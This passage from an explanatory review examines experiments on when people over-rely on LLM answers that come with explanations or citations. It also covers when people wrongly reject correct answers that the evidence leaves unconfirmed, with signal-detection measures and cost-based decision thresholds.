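| Ten passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

The last two columns are calculated from the group averages, with ChatGPT's verdict as the AI answer. H is people's accuracy when ChatGPT was right, and F is 100% minus their accuracy when it was wrong. For people who never saw the verdict, H and F measure how often their own judgement happened to match it.

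People who saw explanations accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. Some of these errors would have happened anyway, because the claims that ChatGPT got wrong were also harder for humans to judge. People without any help made the same mistake in 51% of cases. The explanations therefore added about 14 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8 points because the groups were small. Passages lowered the rate to 46%.

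People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) was similar with all four kinds of help, while their readiness to accept an answer (the criterion) varied by half a standard deviation. In Irons and colleagues' results, the explanation also mainly changed how ready people were to accept an answer. Explanations for and against a claim made people more sceptical, but no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong (p = .009) and fell from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right (p = .008).

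The value of that scepticism depends on how often the model is right. On these figures, people make more correct judgements with the ordinary explanation than with the pair of opposing ones if the model is right more than 60% of the time, and more than with the passages if it is right more than about 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 was above both thresholds. A more accurate model would increase the ordinary explanation's advantage in overall accuracy even if people accepted the same share of its wrong verdicts. Over-reliance can therefore become harder to detect from overall accuracy as models improve.

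Showing people the passages along with the explanation did not restore their ability to catch wrong verdicts. They judged 43% of these correctly, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages, although chance could produce such a gap in groups this small. Si and colleagues claim in their introduction that the combination significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the explanation alone, but the difference was not significant in their own test (p = .15).

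Many participants said they found the explanations convincing, especially ones that quoted the passages. This happened even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT. Participants spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, which suggests that the wrong explanations seldom made them hesitate.

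People who had only an explanation had little to help them catch a wrong one if it was consistent. When they did overrule a wrong verdict, the most common reason (40.7%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called a claim about the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then confirmed that he had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, as the claim said. People who also had the passages mostly relied on those to overrule wrong verdicts (63.5%).

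### When every answer already comes with a verdict

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, kept the AI's answers the same and varied what accompanied them. Their 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta recommended an answer to each question. The researchers did not tell participants that half of Theta's answers were wrong.

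Theta's answer appeared alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to web pages, or with both. Each participant saw all four versions, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The links came from Perplexity, were real and relevant, and generally led to accurate information.

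| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, H | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted, F | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Discrimination, d′ | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Criterion, c | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |

The values of d′ and c are again calculated from the averages. Without sources, d′ is negative, so people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. This is because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible. The differences between the columns are therefore more informative than the rates.

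Explanations raised acceptance of correct answers by 11 percentage points (about 80% higher odds, p = .002) and acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 points. Sources raised acceptance of correct answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points. The difference between these two effects of sources was significant (p = .002). Kim and colleagues do not list the rise for correct answers among their significant results, so the firmer conclusion is that sources made acceptance depend more on whether the answer was correct. People who saw both sources and an explanation accepted 76.9% of wrong answers, close to the rate for the answer alone.

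Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 clicked a link in all four tasks that offered them. Overall, participants clicked in about 26% of these tasks. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly in 37.0% of cases where they clicked, 24.2% where they ignored the links, and 19.5% where there were no links. So even after clicking, they accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful people clicked more often.

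Some of ChatGPT's explanations for wrong answers contained an inconsistency that a reader could spot. For example, ChatGPT answered yes to the Brazil question but gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = .002). But only three of the twelve questions had inconsistent explanations, and the researchers had not introduced the inconsistencies deliberately, so something else about those questions could have contributed. The result agrees with what Si and colleagues' participants wrote about self-contradictions.

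In Kim and colleagues' experiment, Theta gave an answer in every condition, so the verdict cannot explain why people accepted more answers that came with an explanation. Fluency, selected evidence or trust must have contributed. Together they raised acceptance of wrong answers by a modest 4.6 points without sources and 8.7 points with them. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with explanations accepted wrong answers about 34 points more often than people with the full article. The verdict and the missing article may each account for part of this larger gap. The comparison is rough, because people in Kim and colleagues' experiment already accepted 78% of wrong answers without any help, which left little room for an increase.

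An earlier experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), also separated explanations from recommendations. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered LSAT questions. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. All the groups with AI help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words. For the LSAT, whose data Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, it was a short written argument for the recommended answer.

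Explanations did not improve overall accuracy on any of the tasks. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw an explanation. On both beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations for the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. But on book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there and learnt to rely on it less.

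More recent LSAT results point in the opposite direction. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that LLM explanations helped people judge both correct and wrong answers, raising overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. Expert explanations helped less, with an accuracy of 55.5%. Whether people accept wrong answers therefore depends not only on whether they get an explanation, but also on whether they can test its content.

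### Fluent prose and one-sided evidence

Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Responses with an explanation but no sources scored 5.52 when the answer was correct and 5.51 when it was wrong. On average, then, people could not tell justifications of correct answers from justifications of wrong ones. When the answer was wrong and there were no sources, an explanation also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%. It raised participants' confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.47, although they were less often right.

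People may treat the existence of a plausible argument as a reason to accept an answer, however long the argument is. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) showed participants an AI recommendation with no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. Participants agreed with the AI in 88.7%, 90.0% and 90.7% of cases respectively, although agreement was so high that it could hardly rise further. In a second phase, the researchers gave participants an important piece of information and told them that the AI lacked it. Agreement was then 77.3% without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. In this phase, brief reasoning made a difference of about four points, and extensive reasoning had no detectable further effect.

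The way companies train LLMs may strengthen the effect of fluency. After an LLM has learnt to predict text, developers typically train it on examples of good answers and then on people's preferences between pairs of answers. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well readers could judge a model's answers from its justifications at each stage. For one small model on school arithmetic problems, some wrong answers had seemed correct to readers before they saw any justification. Readers caught 71.7% of these errors when the justification came from the version trained on examples, and 60.2% when it came from the version that had also been trained on preferences.

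Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all justifications more fluent and so removes signs that could reveal an error. But the models also became more accurate during training, so their remaining errors may have been harder to detect for reasons unrelated to style. Grouping the answers by how they looked without a justification controls for part of this. The readers were also other LLMs, not people. When Zhu and colleagues compared the LLM readers with 19 students, they found moderate agreement when both saw the justifications. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one, so the justifications did not help people who could already check the mathematics.

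In Zhu and colleagues' tests, LLM readers did not get better at identifying wrong answers when the explanation's style was changed or its confidence was expressed more carefully. They did get better when given information from outside the original justification, such as the results of a fact check. This suggests that missing evidence matters at least as much as polished wording.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested one-sided evidence more directly in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high-school graduates an LLM's answers to difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow the problems but probably not to solve them. Each person judged four correct and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Participants were split into groups of 25. One group saw only the answers,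 while the others also saw the model's reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation in favour of the answer, or arguments for and against it.

People shown only the AI's answer accepted 61% of correct answers and about 53% of wrong ones. Those who also saw a one-sided explanation accepted 75% and about 58%, while those who saw arguments on both sides accepted 68% and about 47%. (The rates for wrong answers are calculated from the reported accuracy.) Every group saw the same kind of AI answer, so the lower acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided arguments suggests that the selection of evidence made the difference. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 11- or 12-point difference between one-sided and two-sided explanations has a standard error of about 7 points.

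Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanations helped people distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but their figures do not clearly support this. People who saw two-sided explanations and people who saw the model's full reasoning had the same accuracy, 60.4%, and the calculated d′ is between 0.5 and 0.6 for both groups. Those who saw the full reasoning accepted more correct answers and more wrong ones. As in Si and colleagues' experiment, the arguments against an answer seem to have offset people's tendency to accept answers without making them better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

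### Trust in the system

Irons and colleagues found that people with explanations trusted the AI more, but this trust may not be why they accepted more wrong answers. Kim and colleagues' results show that explanations can raise acceptance without a change in general trust. Each of their participants saw some of Theta's answers with explanations and some without, in random order. A participant's overall opinion of Theta applied to both, so it cannot explain the difference in acceptance. An explanation could still raise trust in the particular answer it accompanied. In an experiment where each group sees only one kind of material, general trust could also build up over time and add to the effect.

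Trust can also rise without useful evidence. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* reports that people trusted answers more when they had citations, even if the citations were random. Trust was lower when participants checked the citations. Readers who don't check a citation may therefore treat it as a sign of quality, as they may do with an explanation. Several of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that answers with sources seemed more credible, and some distrusted answers without them.

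One experiment appears to contradict the idea that LLM text attracts too much trust. In January 2024, Australian researchers asked 199 people three obscure questions, such as who wrote the *Codex Seraphinianus*. Half saw an answer written by ChatGPT, and the others saw a Google featured snippet, a short website extract selected by Google's software. Participants could agree with the answer, disagree or decline to respond. They gained five cents for a correct response and lost five for a wrong one.

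Trust did not differ overall between the two groups. After the first question, it averaged 5.04 out of 7 for ChatGPT and 4.99 for the snippets. The groups also did not differ reliably in how often they followed the advice on any of the three questions. In both groups, trust fell to about 3.5 by the end, after participants had learnt that at least one recommendation was wrong.

This experiment compared ChatGPT answers with snippets, both of which recommended one answer in fluent prose. To make the wrong snippets, the researchers replaced the correct detail in a real snippet with ChatGPT's invention, so one attributed the *Codex* to Aldo Cataldi instead of Luigi Serafini. Neither group could check its text against a source, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of AI had supplied it. In the framework of Parasuraman and colleagues, both texts offered a decision as well as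 information. In the experiments by Si and colleagues and by Irons and colleagues, participants who read passages had to make that decision themselves.

The result is therefore evidence against the idea that an LLM's wording is more persuasive than ordinary prose, but the evidence is weak. With about 100 people per group and one decision per question, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Almost a quarter of the participants also admitted to looking for information elsewhere, against the instructions. The result does not show what happens when people get an explanation instead of a set of passages or no explanation.

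Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) compared people using LLM-based search, which gave them a direct response, with people using a traditional search engine, who had to compare the results and decide for themselves. Those with the LLM finished faster and were more satisfied with the experience. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the LLM was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

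## Why do people reject correct answers when the evidence is incomplete?

People who checked answers against three passages accepted only 64.7% of the answers and, by the earlier calculation, rejected about 16% of the correct ones. Irons and colleagues speculate that people preferred to reject an answer when the passages did not contain enough information to tell whether it was correct. They do not report which sets of passages were sufficient, so their results cannot show whether this is true.

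### How supporting material falls short

The correct answer about threats to the capercaillie lists predation by pine martens and other carnivores, changes in spring weather caused by climate change, and the resulting loss of eggs and chicks. A passage about pine martens covers only the first item. Search software can also miss passages that paraphrase the answer. For example, BM25 would give a low rank to a paragraph that supports the answer by describing late snow and cold Aprils but doesn't use the words "climate", "spring" or "weather".

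A citation can also fail by leading to a page on the right subject that does not bear on the claim. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) warn in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that a medical source may cover the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that makes the answer correct.

Incomplete evidence can also hide an error. If the AI answer left out the weather, the passages might confirm both of the remaining threats, and readers would need the full article to see that one was missing.

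Suppose that three passages confirm the predation and the loss of eggs and chicks, but none mentions the weather. The person must still click a tick or a cross. The chance that the answer is correct depends on how well the search works. Let r be the chance that the software finds a supporting passage for any given true item. Assume that 70% of answers are correct, that each wrong list contains exactly one false item, and that the passages never confirm or contradict a false item.

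If the list is correct, the probability that the software found exactly two of the three items is 3r²(1 − r). If the list is wrong, the probability that it found both true items is r². The evidence therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 3(1 − r). With r = 0.8, the odds fall from 2.33 (a probability of 70%) to 1.4 (58%). The table gives the result for other values of r, and for an answer with a single item, such as the study's location, when the passages contain nothing about that item.

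| Chance of finding a passage for a true item | Chance that a list is correct, two of three items confirmed | Chance that a one-item answer is correct, nothing found |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 54% |
| 67% | 70% | 44% |
| 80% | 58% | 32% |
| 95% | 26% | 10% |

A gap in the passages is stronger evidence against an answer when the search is good. With a poor search, gaps are common even for correct answers, and the two confirmed items outweigh the missing one. Users rarely know how good the search is, so they can't tell how much a gap should count against an answer.

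People would also need to know what kind of error to expect. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the wrong list of threats named logging, road traffic and feral pigs, and shared no item with the correct list, so confirming two threats would have nearly proved that the answer was correct. The wrong list of recommended actions included feeding stations on the Cairngorms estates, which resembles the correct recommendation, along with hunting restrictions and a public education campaign. Partial confirmation of an answer about actions was therefore much weaker evidence that the whole answer was correct.

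### Excerpts save time but lose facts

Butcher, Zilka and colleagues (2023), in *Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents*, measured how much is lost when people read excerpts instead of whole documents. They built ELICIT (separate from the commercial product Elicit) to turn long documents into tables. Several search methods each select an excerpt and suggest a value for a cell, such as the sex of a murder victim. A person reads the excerpts and decides which value to enter.

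The researchers tried the tool on judges' remarks from 20 British murder cases, which ran from 500 to 14,000 words. A document took 102 seconds on average when each method could offer one excerpt per question, and 227 seconds when each could offer three. These times did not depend on document length. Manual extraction took longer for longer documents, and took about ten times as long as the one-excerpt version for documents of 4,000 words or more.

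The person checking the excerpts entered a wrong value in only 5 of 260 cases, so precision, the share of entered values that were right, was close to that of manual work. Recall, the share of a document's facts that reached the table, was much lower, averaging 0.56 with one excerpt and 0.78 with three. Butcher and colleagues also used the tool to find ten kinds of grooming behaviour in online chats between convicted sex offenders and adults posing as children. In that task, recall was 0.33 with one excerpt and 0.75 with three.

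Irons and colleagues cite this work as evidence that participants with excerpts were more prone to missing key information. Butcher and colleagues, however, attribute the missing information to the search. They reason that a missing fact usually meant none of the methods had found the relevant text, because the person was nearly always right about the excerpts shown. This is not under-reliance, because nobody rejected a correct answer.

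The same search failure would have a different effect in a verification task, where the AI answer already states the fact and the person looks for support but finds none. If a search succeeded as often as the three-excerpt version of ELICIT did on the murder cases (78%), a one-item answer with no support found would have about a 34% chance of being correct, under the assumptions of the table above. With the one-excerpt version (56%), the chance would be about 51%. A person who rejects the answer would therefore be right about two-thirds of the time in the first case and about half the time in the second.

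The five mistakes came from excerpts that contradicted each other. In one case, the user recorded a murder as not premeditated after reading a single sentence from the judge. In the full text, the judge did not find a significant degree of planning, but also did not find so little that the sentence should be reduced. The tool's users were its developers and their collaborators, who knew how it worked, so members of the public might misjudge excerpts more often.

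### Short explanations and doubts about the system

Missing detail can also lower people's opinion of the system that gave the answer. *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, 2015) describes a study in which seven clinicians with no special knowledge of balance disorders diagnosed fictional patients. The clinicians typed each patient's details into a computer, which gave them a suggested diagnosis. The researchers had prepared the eight suggested diagnoses in advance, and half of them were wrong.

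Four clinicians saw an explanation that listed the medical history, symptoms and examination results behind the diagnosis. The other three saw only the examination results.

| | Fuller explanation | Thinner explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses rejected | 1 of 13 | 3 of 12 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 11 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
| Right decisions overall | 16 of 28 | 14 of 24 |

Bussone and colleagues conclude that fuller explanations led to over-reliance and thinner ones to "self-reliance", their term for rejecting correct suggestions. As in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, overall accuracy was similar but the type of error changed. But Bussone and colleagues' numbers are far too small to establish this pattern, and they ran no statistical tests. One clinician made two of the three mistaken rejections in the group with thinner explanations, and another in the same group accepted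 all eight diagnoses.

The clinicians' comments are more useful than the counts. One who saw the thinner explanation complained that the system was "focusing solely on the investigation, the examinations", whereas the clinician paid more attention to the patient's history. Another concluded that the system did not think like a clinician. Both groups had every detail about the patient on paper, but the thinner explanation changed what the clinicians believed the system had taken into account. That belief had no basis, since the researchers had fixed the diagnoses beforehand and varied only how many facts appeared on the screen.

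A person who reads passages to check an AI answer could similarly blame the answer for evidence that the search software missed. Longer explanations are not an obvious remedy, because the clinicians who saw them accepted most of the wrong diagnoses. Some clinicians asked for signs both for and against a diagnosis, but in other experiments such two-sided explanations made people reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

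### Physicians and unsupportive citations

Chanda and colleagues examined how physicians respond when a citation fails to support an answer. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each, which produced 736 decisions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an LLM-based system that searches guidelines and a textbook, along with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage had enough information to support CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer.

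The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. Using the two measures proposed by Schemmer and colleagues, Chanda and colleagues found that physicians adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right. Both rates differed greatly between answers with and without a citation that the physician considered supportive.

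| | At least one supportive citation | No supportive citation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice adopted | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Wrong advice resisted | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians rejected correct advice in 66% of cases when they found no citation supporting it, compared with 23% when they found one. Without such a citation, they also resisted nearly all the wrong advice. But when they saw apparent support for wrong advice, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

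The lack of a supportive citation was some evidence that CORA's answer was wrong, but not strong evidence. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found a supportive citation, and 65.8% of the time when fewer did. About a fifth of the questions fell into the second group, even though the study used only questions for which CORA's software had classified the retrieved material as sufficient. This suggests that the software's classification of evidence as complete can differ from readers' judgments.

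Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the difference. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already doubted it may have judged the passages more harshly, even though they were told to rate the support regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. The figures on wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and no group saw CORA's answers without citations. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle the matter by pairing both correct and wrong answers with passages that support them, merely share their topic, or contradict them.

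### Is it an error to reject an unproven answer?

People have to decide without knowing whether the answer is correct, so rejecting a correct answer can be reasonable and still count as under-reliance. The task can also be ambiguous. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, some participants may have clicked the cross to mean "these passages do not support the answer". If so, they would have been right to reject a correct answer that the passages did not confirm.

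Whether to accept an uncertain answer depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct, given everything the person has seen. C_w is the cost of accepting a wrong answer, and C_r is the cost of rejecting a correct one. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_w, because it does harm only if the answer is wrong. Rejecting has an expected cost of pC_r. Accepting is better when

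(1 − p)C_w < pC_r

which rearranges to

p > C_w / (C_w + C_r)

Suppose that 70% of answers are correct and the evidence would look the same whether an answer was correct or wrong. Then p stays at 0.7. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the threshold is 0.5 and the person should accept. Over 100 answers, accepting all leads to 30 mistakes and rejecting all leads to 70. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the threshold is 0.9 and the person should reject. Counting each rejected correct answer as one unit of harm, accepting everything would then cause 30 × 9 = 270 units, and rejecting everything would cause 70. The two policies are equally harmful when accepting a wrong answer is 7/3, or about 2.3, times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

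However, finding no support for an answer lowers p unless the search is useless, because false statements seldom have a passage that supports them. In the example of the three threats, p is 58% if the search finds support for 80% of true items. The person should then accept the list if a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection are equally bad, and reject it if a wrong acceptance is more than 1.4 times as bad.

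In many jobs, accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a correct one. A data curator who rejects a correct detail may only have to look it up again, while a wrong detail that enters a medical database may stay there unnoticed. A lawyer who doubts a genuine case loses a few minutes, but one who cites an invented case may have to explain it to a judge. Rejecting whatever the evidence does not confirm is sensible in such work. It makes less sense when the rejected answer won't be checked again, such as when a rater marks a correct answer as wrong and a company trains its model on that rating.

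We can also use the same rule to work out how much worse one mistake would have to be than the other to justify how people behaved. By the earlier calculation from Irons and colleagues' averages, people with passages rejected answers that had up to a 67% chance of being correct. That threshold is right if accepting a wrong answer is about twice as bad as rejecting a correct one. For people with the full article, accepting a wrong answer would have to be about 1.2 times as bad, and for people with explanations, about 0.3 times as bad. Participants had no obvious reason to weigh the mistakes differently depending on the material they were given, since Irons and colleagues paid them all the same hourly rate.

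People with passages may instead have overestimated how often the AI was wrong. Irons and colleagues do not mention telling participants that about 70% of the answers were correct. If people with passages assumed that only half were, their threshold would mean accepting answers with at least a 47% chance of being correct. That is close to 50%, the best threshold when accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one. Seeing answers that the passages didn't confirm could have made them think the AI was wrong that often. But they trusted the AI's answers no less than people with the full article did.

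The rule suggests that the physicians were too cautious when they found no supportive citation. In 75 such cases, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 50 and the physician in 25. The physicians ended with the right answer in 40, but would have done so in 50 if they had always switched to CORA's answer. Always keeping their own answer would have been better than always switching only if giving up a correct answer were more than twice as harmful as failing to adopt one. The physicians could not have known these numbers, and some people may well think that a doctor should not abandon a diagnosis without evidence.

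### What a "cannot tell" option changes

Outside an experiment, a person who cannot tell can often leave the answer open and look further. This has its own cost, C_u, such as the time it takes to read the article or ask a colleague. Leaving the answer open is the best choice when C_u is smaller than the expected cost of accepting and the expected cost of rejecting, which is the case when

C_u / C_r < p < 1 − C_u / C_w

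Suppose accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one each carry a penalty of 1, and looking further carries a penalty of 0.2. The person should then answer "cannot tell" whenever p, the probability that the answer is correct, is between 0.2 and 0.8. The list with two confirmed threats (58%) and the answer with uninformative evidence (70%) both fall in this range. If the penalty for accepting a wrong answer rises to 9, the upper limit rises to about 0.98, so the person should accept only answers that are almost certain. If both mistakes carry a penalty of 1 and looking further carries a penalty above 0.5, "cannot tell" is never the best choice, so the person loses nothing by having to accept or reject.

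A third button, for leaving an answer open, would also make experiments easier to interpret. With only a tick and a cross, a researcher cannot tell whether a person who chose the cross thought the passages contradicted the answer or found nothing about it. With the third button, a cross would more often mean that the person believes the answer is wrong. But people could also accept fewer correct answers, because someone who would have ticked a partly confirmed list might now leave it open.

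Researchers would therefore have to report how many correct and how many wrong answers people left undecided. Otherwise, a person who always clicked "cannot tell" would appear to make no errors. People may also click it to avoid the work of checking. Experiments with an "I don't know" response address this possibility.

Someone must still resolve the undecided answers. Irons and colleagues measured average checking times of 33.0 seconds per answer with passages and 45.8 seconds with the full article. At those speeds, people who began with passages and then opened the article for each undecided answer would save time overall if they left fewer than about 28% of the answers undecided. The real limit is probably lower, because undecided answers tend to be harder and would take longer than average to check.

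ELICIT lets users who find an excerpt insufficient open a window with more of the surrounding text. The feature only helps people who notice that something is missing. The user who recorded the murder as not premeditated needed the judge's fuller remarks, but had already seen a sentence that seemed to settle the question.

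## Do people read the evidence they are given?

Supporting material can prevent errors only if people use it. Irons and colleagues could not measure how often people do, because they excluded participants who had not opened theirs. Evidence can fail to help in three ways. For example, a person checking whether scientists used drones to study the capercaillie might never open the article. They might open it but miss or misread the paragraph about camera traps. Or they might understand the paragraph but still believe the scientists used drones, because the AI answer seems more convincing. A more prominent link would help only in the first case.

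In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people deal with false statements from chatbots, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) similarly separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). They also separate attempted from successful verification, since people can consult a source without finding the error. Someone who opens the capercaillie article has attempted verification, and succeeds if they find the camera traps. By their classification, all 18 studies in the review examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Most of these studies therefore can't show at which step the evidence failed to help.

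### Evidence in the same window

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) recorded how often people opened documents placed next to an AI system's answer. Their 208 participants, recruited through Prolific, each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites such as Snopes. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw an LLM's verdict of true or false and the model's certainty as a percentage. The researchers chose the claims so that half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click either of two boxes in the same window to read a document on which the model had based its verdict.

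Participants were in three groups of about 70. One group saw a verdict explanation, which summarised how the documents supported the verdict. Another saw an uncertainty explanation, which quoted passages that agreed or conflicted with the claim and described how those passages affected the model's certainty. The third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and certainty.

64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In the group without an explanation, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given one. The explanations therefore seem to have replaced some of the reading. Both kinds quoted or summarised the documents, so some people may have felt they had already seen the relevant parts.

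For each claim, participants chose to use the AI's prediction or to "do more research". They used 73.4% of correct predictions and 35.7% of wrong ones.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened both documents for every claim | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Used the prediction when it was correct | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
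| Discrimination, d′ | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Criterion, c | −0.05 | −0.22 | −0.12 |

People who opened fewer documents were about as good at telling correct predictions from wrong ones, judging by values of d′ and c calculated from the group averages, with "use" counted as acceptance. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the prediction (p = .16), whether it was correct or wrong. In several other experiments, though, explanations made people accept more wrong answers. Warren and colleagues suggest that their explanations were less misleading because they pointed to specific parts of the evidence, which made mismatches between explanation and evidence easier to notice. One participant wrote that reading the explanations sometimes exposed errors in the AI's logic.

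They also conclude that having the evidence allowed people to evaluate the AI's output successfully. The experiment cannot show this, because all three groups had the documents. A fourth group that saw only the AI's output was needed to measure how many of the wrong predictions people would have used without the documents.

Because participants could choose "do more research", these rates also do not measure under-reliance in the usual way. Someone who thought a correct prediction was probably right, but wanted another source before publishing it, would have chosen this option, which may be sensible caution. Similarly, people who declined to use a wrong prediction had not necessarily spotted the error. Warren and colleagues asked participants who chose more research whether the AI was incorrect or they needed more information, but the rates above combine the two reasons. The 35.7% is easier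 to interpret because using a wrong prediction is over-reliance.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that reprints the study, gives a correlation of .425 between trust and reliance. Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations within each of the three groups (−.35, −.17 and −.35). Average trust was nearly the same in all three, between 32.0 and 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, so three negative correlations could not combine into a positive one that large. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the .425 is best set aside.

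### Why so many people opened the documents

Warren and colleagues contrast their result, that 64% of people opened everything, with earlier experiments in which an AI system linked to external web pages and, by their account, people clicked 10–28% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because a click rate is usually the share of occasions on which someone opened anything. Kim and colleagues' experiment, one of the earlier ones with external links, allows a closer comparison, since it found that only 15% of participants clicked a link every time. The gap is therefore even larger than the usual figures suggest.

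Warren and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Their documents were in the task window, the explanations referred to them, and participants may have thought that more was at stake in fact-checking than in answering questions. The references in the explanations can't account for much, because people without an explanation opened the most documents. The stakes are also a doubtful reason, since Warren and colleagues cite a click rate of only about 7% for health questions. The documents' placement in the task window is the most plausible of the three. Opening a box there takes one click and keeps the claim in view, while a link takes the reader to a new page where they must find the relevant part.

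Other features of the experiment may have encouraged reading. Participants had five minutes for each claim before the documents disappeared. The researchers had announced that the main task would take 25 to 30 minutes, and they paid everyone a flat £4.50, so participants had already set the time aside. In the instructions, the researchers asked participants to imagine that their job was to release assessments of claims, mentioned the documents, and told them to consider only the information provided. Someone who asks a chatbot a question at work has no such instructions and usually wants to get on with something else.

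People might have relied on the documents even more if they had simply been asked to judge each claim. Before the main experiment, Warren and colleagues watched five people do the task while thinking aloud. The first three had to decide whether each claim was true or false, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. To draw attention back to the AI, the researchers then added the time limit and changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction.

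To isolate the effect of having to click to see the evidence, researchers would have to show the same documents in a box to some people and behind a link to others, giving both groups the same instructions, time and pay.

### When people can search the web

People who use a chatbot in daily life can also check its answers elsewhere. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let 199 participants from Prolific do this in an experiment. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions. Beside each question, a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 showed its answer and links to sources. Three of its six answers were wrong. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins and the wrong one was Asian elephants. Participants were randomly assigned either a chatbot with a neutral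 style or one with a warm style, which included emojis and friendly remarks.

Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, click a button that opened Google's search results, or use any other website or AI system. A browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages they visited. This is a better way to measure whether they tried to check the answers than asking them afterwards, although it doesn't show what they read on each page.

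On a typical question, about 55% of participants visited at least one page that was not an AI system or an AI-written summary. Most participants did this for every question or for none. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited such pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some.

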